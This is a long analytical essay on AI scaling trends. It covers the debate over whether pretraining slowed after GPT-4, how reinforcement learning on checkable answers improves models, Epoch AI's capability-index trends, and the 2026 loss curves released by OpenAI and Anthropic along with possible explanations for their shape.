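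The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied mainly on unnamed sources, and neither included a loss figure that outsiders could check. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to start the company Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that "everyone is looking for the next thing". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that there was no wall.

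Sutskever said at the NeurIPS conference in December that pretraining in its current form would have to end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. A year later, in the interview where he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, he said that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise far worse than people do. These claims are compatible with the scaling laws, which predict only the loss.

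### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Outside estimates put its training compute at about ten times that of the original GPT-4, or around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the unofficial figures for GPT-4 are right. OpenAI published these scores for it, alongside GPT-4o and o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
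| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test and answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o or o3-mini. But it cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and o3-mini was better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer platform within five months of its release.

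The disappointment looks somewhat overdone in hindsight. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores 126.2, the last version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is 11.4 points, not much less than the 13.2-point gain from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These estimates are rough, with a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 121 to 130.

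Compute does not explain all 11.4 points. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5 and cost a small fraction as much to use. Two years of improvements in data and training methods had evidently allowed a much cheaper model to reach the same score.

### Why the largest runs paused

Sutskever's explanation was a shortage of text, and others thought that each increase in compute had simply begun to buy less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* sets out two more explanations, both temporary. One is that the hardware arrived late. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so using 100 times GPT-4's compute in the same period would take

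25,000 × 100 / 3 ≈ 830,000 H100s

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. To release a model 100 times larger every two years, a company would have to multiply its computing capacity by ten every year, which You considers unrealistic.

The other explanation is that companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models, mainly by training them to reason. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was not dead and would be competitive again once the returns from reasoning fell to the same level. GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits this account because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to pretrain it than to pretrain GPT-4.5.

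OpenAI may also have had its own technical problems. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years before about March 2026. By that account, its next successful run benefited from two years of accumulated research and a large amount of unused compute.

If returns had weakened for good, later and larger runs should also disappoint, but if the cause was late hardware or failing engineering, improvement should resume. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as the team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight", and credited better pretraining as well as better later training. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 7 points higher on ECI than the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not disclose how much compute it used,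 so some of the improvement in pretraining may have come from better methods rather than a larger run.

OpenAI's loss figures, published a year later, also suggest a pause. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell slowly from 2022 to 2025 and then about seven times faster. Raschka took the figures as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued. The late-hardware and engineering explanations now look more plausible than a permanent limit, at least for OpenAI. Cheaper gains from other kinds of training probably explain why nobody hurried more.

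### Ord and Nesov on what "slowing" means

People who argued about the slowdown often meant different things by it. The philosopher Toby Ord separated three claims: that loss still falls with compute as the scaling laws predict, that the compute for leading models is growing as fast as before, and that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute is as useful in practice as it used to be.

Ord did not dispute the first claim. He rejected the second, estimating that growth in training compute had fallen from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. He cited Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI's leading model almost three years after GPT-4 had used only about twice GPT-4's total training compute. He also rejected the third, citing GPT-4.5 and the models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had scaled the most without taking the lead. He suggested that one possible cause was that developers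 had already used all the books and were now adding less valuable text. He thought pretraining was contributing about half as much to AI progress as it had before GPT-4.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, disputed the second claim. He argued that growth in pretraining compute had not slowed and would continue steadily until about 2028. Growth had seemed to pause because no released model had used the extra compute to become more capable. In his view, the first to do so were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, with perhaps 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute. He expected models of 2028 to 2030 to use about 900 times as much compute as GPT-4.

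An increase of 900 times between 2023 and 2029 is about 3.1 times a year (3.1⁶ ≈ 900), so Ord and Nesov roughly agree about the current pace and disagree mainly about the past. GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3 and came out less than three years later, a growth rate of between four and five times a year. Ord compares today's growth with a rate of more than ten times a year, but that rate is from earlier years, when companies were starting from very little.

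Nesov and Ord also interpret the cost of running large models differently. Nesov treats it as a cause of delay. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he expected OpenAI to wait until 2028 or 2029 for gigawatts of Google's TPU chips, which he considers crucial, unless Google supplied them sooner. Ord replied that if companies cannot afford to serve a larger model, that is part of why pretraining has stalled, not a reason to deny that it has.

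The third claim is the hardest to test. A fair test would train models at two scales with the same recipe and compare them on practical work, but no company has published such a test at this size. xAI's models are weak evidence because, according to Transformer, some observers think they lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that training compute would increase substantially that year, probably mostly for pretraining, and that the returns would be large.

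### How a model learns from checked answers

The cheaper gains came from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. DeepSeek used a simple version of this for its R1 model in January 2025. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts. Each attempt gets a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

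advantage = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the two right attempts, including any steps that did not help. Over many problems, useless steps appear about as often in wrong attempts as in right ones, so their effects should mostly cancel.

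Reinforcement learning doesn't require people to write out the intermediate steps of a solution, but each attempt provides less information to learn from. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens and end with a single right-or-wrong signal, which carries at most one bit. In pretraining, a text of that length provides 10,000 predictions to learn from. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

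Reinforcement learning can still achieve a lot. DeepSeek applied it directly to the base model of V3, with no worked examples, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. On ECI, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released a month later, scores 139.7. An updated R1 reached 142.0 in May 2025. Because V3 and R1 share a base model, comparing them isolates the effect of the later training much better than comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores.

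### What more reinforcement learning buys

In October 2025, Ord used OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3 to estimate how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with compute. When OpenAI gave o1 100 times as much compute to answer each question, its score on the AIME contest rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. The charted line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times the compute.

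Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier work had suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times as much compute per answer to improve as much as it would from 100 times as much training compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as compute per answer does, it would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the 100-fold increase in pretraining compute that used to separate one GPT generation from the next.

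Companies could afford increases on that scale at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the next tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that further scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

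Ord's estimate depends on a chain of rough comparisons. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, AIME is one narrow test, and the exchange rate with pretraining comes partly from a study of the board game Hex. The estimate also assumes that the training method stays fixed. Progress did not slow when predicted. The best ECI score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the pace since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Some of this gain came from larger pretraining runs, so it does not refute Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning alone.

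Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the curve directly, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, to

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which training has achieved half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the score rises. With made-up values of R₀ = 30%, A = 60%, B = 1 and M = 10,000 GPU-hours, the score is 45% after 10,000 hours, 57% after 100,000 and 59.7% after a million. The ceiling can be well below a perfect score, whereas a pretraining loss curve flattens only towards the entropy of the text, where nothing is left to learn.

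Larger models, larger batches and longer reasoning all raised the ceiling, while some methods that looked better at first levelled off lower. Several popular design choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the rest. They tested mainly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curves do not show how well the skills transfer to other kinds.

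This is a clearer case of training getting stuck than anything in the pretraining curves. Two runs that start from the same model can level off at different scores because of how they were trained, however much compute they use. But better methods can raise the score at which training levels off, so extrapolating one recipe's curve is a poor way to estimate the limits of reinforcement learning.

### Faster progress from late 2024

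Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a separate index of mathematics benchmarks, METR's time horizon (the length, in human working time, of software tasks that a model completes half the time), and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems). For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later models' results.

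The first three had sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best overall, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the ECI trend at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, up from 6 before. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the new line was already about 5 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

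The two trend lines help explain the reception of GPT-4.5. On the day of its release, the older trend predicted a best score of 135.6 and the reasoning trend predicted 143.8. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, two points above the first and six below the second. It was a good model by the standards of 2024, but people were comparing it with o1, a reasoning model.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. Models tested on it get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

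By late 2026, some observers thought that Anthropic's progress had accelerated again, this time because AI agents were helping to develop AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once, by about a factor of two. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and took the lead, which made it look as if the whole industry had accelerated, and Anthropic caught up when it sped up in late 2025. If each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, there is no second acceleration for AI agents to explain.

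Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending that second period to July lowers the rate to 19, because Claude Opus 5 did not beat Fable 5. With so few models, the timing of one release changes the result a lot.

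The timing alone does not show what caused the second speed-up. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason by February 2025, well before late 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that large-scale reasoning training came later. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause may instead be a single large increase in compute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Such an increase would bring some future progress forward, and the company could not repeat it at the same rate.

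### Answers the model never finds

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the local-optimum problem, because a model can only learn from successes it already sometimes achieves. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The difficulty rises steeply as the right method becomes rarer, as a simple case shows. Suppose a model uses the right method with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training adjusts z to increase the average reward. The slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.01, and about 0.000001 when p is 0.000001. In the limit of small steps, a run that starts at p = 0.000001 takes about 9,000 times as long to reach p = 0.5 as one that starts at p = 0.01. Strictly, this is a plateau and not a local optimum, as with parity, but a run with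 a limited budget may never leave it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models escape such plateaus in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem up to hundreds of times and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one try, but the base models overtook them with many tries. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained version.

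Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its tries and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 95% but makes the model's answers less varied, so it stops using the approach that worked for B. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 tries per problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did enable it to solve new ones. The limit therefore came from how the models explored rather than from what the networks could represent, as in the multiplication experiment.

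Longer training gave a different result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and the researchers periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep changing. On some puzzles, the starting model failed on every attempt, while the trained model almost always succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On mathematics problems where it was already strong, training sometimes narrowed the range it could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

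Pass@k can also overstate reasoning ability, because a model given hundreds of tries can reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used another model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems even with many tries. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that base models did solve hard problems properly, so guessing probably explains only part of the base models' success with many tries.

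The distinction between reliability and new ability matters less for long problems. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, so no feasible number of tries would produce it. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, the chance rises to 37%, even though the base model could already do every step. At 90%, the model would have no successful proofs of this length to learn from, but training on shorter problems could raise its accuracy first. A commenter on LessWrong argued that a series of gradually harder questions might take a model very far from where it started, since even a model with 70 million parameters solves a fair number of competition problems if it gets 10,000 tries.

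The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make a strict version of the limit hard to believe, because nobody had written the answers down for a model to memorise. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of results from AI. Earlier, mathematicians had used the model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao described the counterexample as very quick to verify and very unlikely to come from brute force.

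But the discoveries do not show that reinforcement learning alone removed the limit. The models were also built on larger base models and used much more compute per problem, and some had expert guidance. Nobody has published a test of how often their base models would have found the same results. Mathematics is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof and reward progress long before the proof is complete.

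### Testing the claim that the recipe is a dead end

Sceptics had argued since the GPT-3 era that no amount of scaling would be enough. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* points out that falling loss proves little by itself. A program that only looked up what came next in a huge table of its training text would also approach the lowest possible loss, given enough text and memory, but nobody could build one large enough to be intelligent. The question is whether language models can become intelligent with a practical amount of data and compute. The post also notes that methods often solve an easy version of a problem and then stop improving. Decision trees classify about 45% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but cannot get close to 99%.

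These arguments justify caution but include no dated predictions. Thane Ruthenis made several in *A Bear Case* in March 2025, shortly after GPT-4.5 came out. He accepted the scaling laws but thought loss would become less and less connected to usefulness. He predicted that language models would remain tools and that general AI would need a different approach, which would probably come in the 2030s.

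He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4, and GPT-5 scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5. The two gains were about equal, but the first took almost two years and the second less than six months. This comparison does not quite test his prediction, because he meant a model with far more pretraining and correctly predicted that OpenAI would use the name GPT-5 for something else. He also expected "meaningless benchmark jumps", so a benchmark index cannot show whether he was right.

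Software is a better test of the prediction that models would permanently fail at complex work. Ruthenis wrote that agents broke down once a program became complex and were hardly better at staying on track than in the GPT-3.5 era. By 2026, Redwood Research found that models could often complete massive software tasks if the results were easy to check. The tasks they could do with 90% reliability were much shorter, but their success on the massive ones contradicts the prediction.

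It fits fairly well with another of his predictions, that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond areas where answers are easy to verify. WeirdML's steady trend is weak evidence for this. Epoch AI lacked long-running benchmarks outside mathematics and programming, so most of the data needed to test the prediction are missing.

On mathematics, he was too optimistic in the short run and too pessimistic after that. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, when the best scores on its main tiers were only about 40%. But he doubted that longer reasoning would lead to mathematics being "solved", and he expected reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. That last prediction failed within about a year. He had also written that if models solved mathematics, it might invalidate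 the rest of his predictions. Models have not literally solved mathematics, but they have come much closer than he expected.

His underlying argument is harder to dismiss than his individual predictions. A comment on *A Bear Case* restates it in terms of gradient descent. Memorising more facts is an easier way to lower the loss than learning to pursue a goal over many steps, so a model may run out of data and compute long before training forces it to learn to pursue goals. This resembles the shortcut in next-token training, where a model learned the easy part of a path and never learned to plan. Reinforcement learning changes this because it rewards finishing the task, which a model can't do by recalling facts alone.

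Another comment in that discussion predicts that models trained this way will learn to work for a fixed number of steps rather than learn a general method, and that each extension will need steeply rising amounts of compute. Abbe and colleagues had seen something similar on a small scale, when a model trained on walks of 6 steps failed on walks of 12. The time horizons that METR measures lengthened faster after 2024, so developers have been able to supply the compute for the extensions so far. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show how long developers can keep doing this.

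## 2026: the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most techniques in modern AI harness abilities that come from one simpler process, training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. On that view, loss is the natural measure of progress. He wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

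The data cover 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase, the kind of text on which it had forecast GPT-4's loss in 2023. Code is more repetitive than prose, so these losses are far below Chinchilla's on web text and cannot be compared with them directly.

The table gives six of the values. The first two come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and the others from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss to perplexity.

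| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The gap of 0.08 per token between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 adds up to 80 over 1,000 tokens, so GPT-4 gave a typical passage of that length a probability e⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁴, times as high as GPT-3.5 did. An ideal compression program built on GPT-3.5 would need about 179 bytes to store the passage, and one built on GPT-4 would need about 164.

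The average does not show which tokens GPT-4 predicted better. It may have given every token an 8% higher probability, or it may have made 40 of the 1,000 tokens about seven times as likely and done no better on the rest. The second improvement would matter much more to a programmer if those 40 tokens decided whether the code worked.

### The abilities that Pachocki ties to each loss

*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the fullest list of these abilities. At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing, which made OpenAI's later reasoning models possible. Below 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. At about 0.76, they began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's researchers saw answers to questions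 they had considered for years appear in the company's chat. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, including some that nobody yet knows how to test.

He matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Over the same years, OpenAI also changed its reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer, so an ability that appeared at a lower loss did not necessarily come from the lower loss. The list is a reasonable summary of what happened at one company, but it gives little basis for predicting which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70.

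Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code either, so it is unclear how much of the removable loss OpenAI removed. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, GPT-4o would have been 0.30 above it and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.16 above it, so OpenAI would have removed almost half. If the lowest possible loss were 0.30, OpenAI would have removed about a quarter. Pachocki suggests that close to the lowest possible loss, a tiny fall in loss could go with a large gain in intelligence.

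### METR's two trend lines

Two days later, Cotra and Denain of the evaluation organisation METR plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. According to 机器之心, METR gave a range of about 4 to 10 times for the speed-up.

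OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate, or almost three years at the slower rate.

The first line averages two very different periods. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Most of the early decline therefore came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Even if we date GPT-3.5 to the beginning of 2022, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year over that step, three times the rate of the fitted line. The whole curve is better described as a drop, a long flat stretch and a second, larger drop.

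By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, the second drop began with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the drop only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached in February 2025, and only losses below about 0.87 were new for the company.

According to the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If compute had grown by the same factor each year and OpenAI had changed nothing else, the curve should have gradually flattened. It steepened instead, so something must have sped up in 2026, unless the measurements are misleading.

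### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's losses on 4 December. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary by oaoage on a Japanese site, reports that the two companies' loss values therefore cannot be compared directly, but the slopes of their curves can.

The first Claude model had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available model, reached 0.237 that autumn. Anthropic also reported losses for three unreleased models: 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

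机器之心 says this curve turns sharply downwards in 2026, which seems exaggerated for the released models. Their loss fell by about 0.020 a year from the first Claude to Mythos Preview, and by between 0.02 and 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Only the unreleased models' loss fell much faster, at about 0.05 a year, an estimate based on three points within three months.

Since Anthropic's losses are much smaller, percentages are a fairer comparison, although they also depend on the unknown entropy of each company's code. The loss of Anthropic's released models fell by roughly 7% a year before April 2026 and 10% a year afterwards. OpenAI's fell by roughly 2% a year before its break and 19% a year after. Anthropic had no pause as long as OpenAI's and no rebound as steep.

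### What could have caused the fall

More compute alone probably does not explain GPT-6.2 Astra's lower loss, though it is the simplest explanation. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, and its loss was only about 0.034 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is another 0.115 lower. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.034, that would have taken more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, which no company could supply. GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient run, in which case this overstates the compute OpenAI needed. Even so, a single larger run using the 2025 recipe is very unlikely to account for the whole fall.

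A post by gw gives an explanation specific to OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, and Brockman's description fits gw's view that OpenAI had built up a backlog of research and unused compute while it failed to scale up pretraining. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for another increase in scale. He does not claim to know that this happened, but he calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

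Anthropic's curve has no similar break, which supports his explanation. A cause that affected the whole industry should have produced a break in both curves, whereas a backlog at OpenAI would affect only OpenAI's. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if he is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly, perhaps at about the average rate from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which was 0.04 a year. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 shows no slowing yet.

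Better algorithms would have to make up most of any backlog, and Anthropic has given the most direct evidence for them. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. That is less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5. According to 机器之心, Kaplan adds that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would still need a lot of compute. Anthropic had been campaigning for regulators to lower their compute thresholds, and this statement supports its case, but it is also a specific factual claim about the company's own runs.

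Changes to the training data could have had a similar effect. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from dull work, such as deciding how much code to include. OpenAI's test consists of code, so adding code to the training data could lower the loss on that test more than the loss on other text. OpenAI has not said how its data mixture changed.

AI systems may also have helped with the research. In November, METR published a report on AI research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers from it that extra labour from AI had already roughly doubled the speed of progress, though he thinks reinforcement learning had separately made progress easier. This evidence concerns Anthropic's research as a whole, not pretraining at OpenAI.

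The timing also makes it unlikely that help from AI started the fall, though it could have contributed to the later models in the curve. A lab that releases a model in March after a three- or four-month training run has to settle most of the design in the previous year, when AI agents were weaker. According to 杨, Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, but he expects an avalanche of fundamental advances in 2027 at the earliest.

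### Whether the fall is a measurement artefact

Toby Ord, who had argued that pretraining was slowing, worried that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small set makes each loss less certain, but OpenAI tested every model on the same text. An unusually hard passage therefore raises all the losses, and most of that error cancels when we compare two models. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14.

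GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with about 100,000 different tokens. OpenAI moved to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. It is unclear whether Pachocki's figures correct for this.

If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 per old token, well below GPT-4's 0.91. The flat stretch in the uncorrected curve would then hide a real improvement in 2024. The tokenizer change would not create a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again and the new one produced more tokens.

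The age of the test set could make newer models look better than they are. If OpenAI took its snapshot of the code recently, newer models would have seen more of the libraries and conventions in it, and would predict them better without being better at anything else. This might explain a gradual decline in loss, but it explains a sudden one less well, because GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 despite being much newer.

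Anthropic's losses fell over the same years on different code, so OpenAI's test set cannot explain the whole decline. It is more certain that losses fell than how steeply they fell. Of the explanations, delayed research best accounts for the date of the break, and better methods for its size. More compute probably contributed to both.

### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it measures how well a raw model compresses text and can be used to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. To show what loss leaves out, he compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

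| Model | Loss on own company's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. Lorica attributes much of the capability gap to reinforcement learning, since o3 had far more of it. Writing out its reasoning also helps o3 on the benchmarks but doesn't lower its loss, which measures only how well it predicts the next token of existing code.

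GPT-4.5 predicts code clearly better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower. Ranking OpenAI's models of early 2025 by loss would have put o3, the strongest reasoner, behind GPT-4.5, which was much worse at mathematics.

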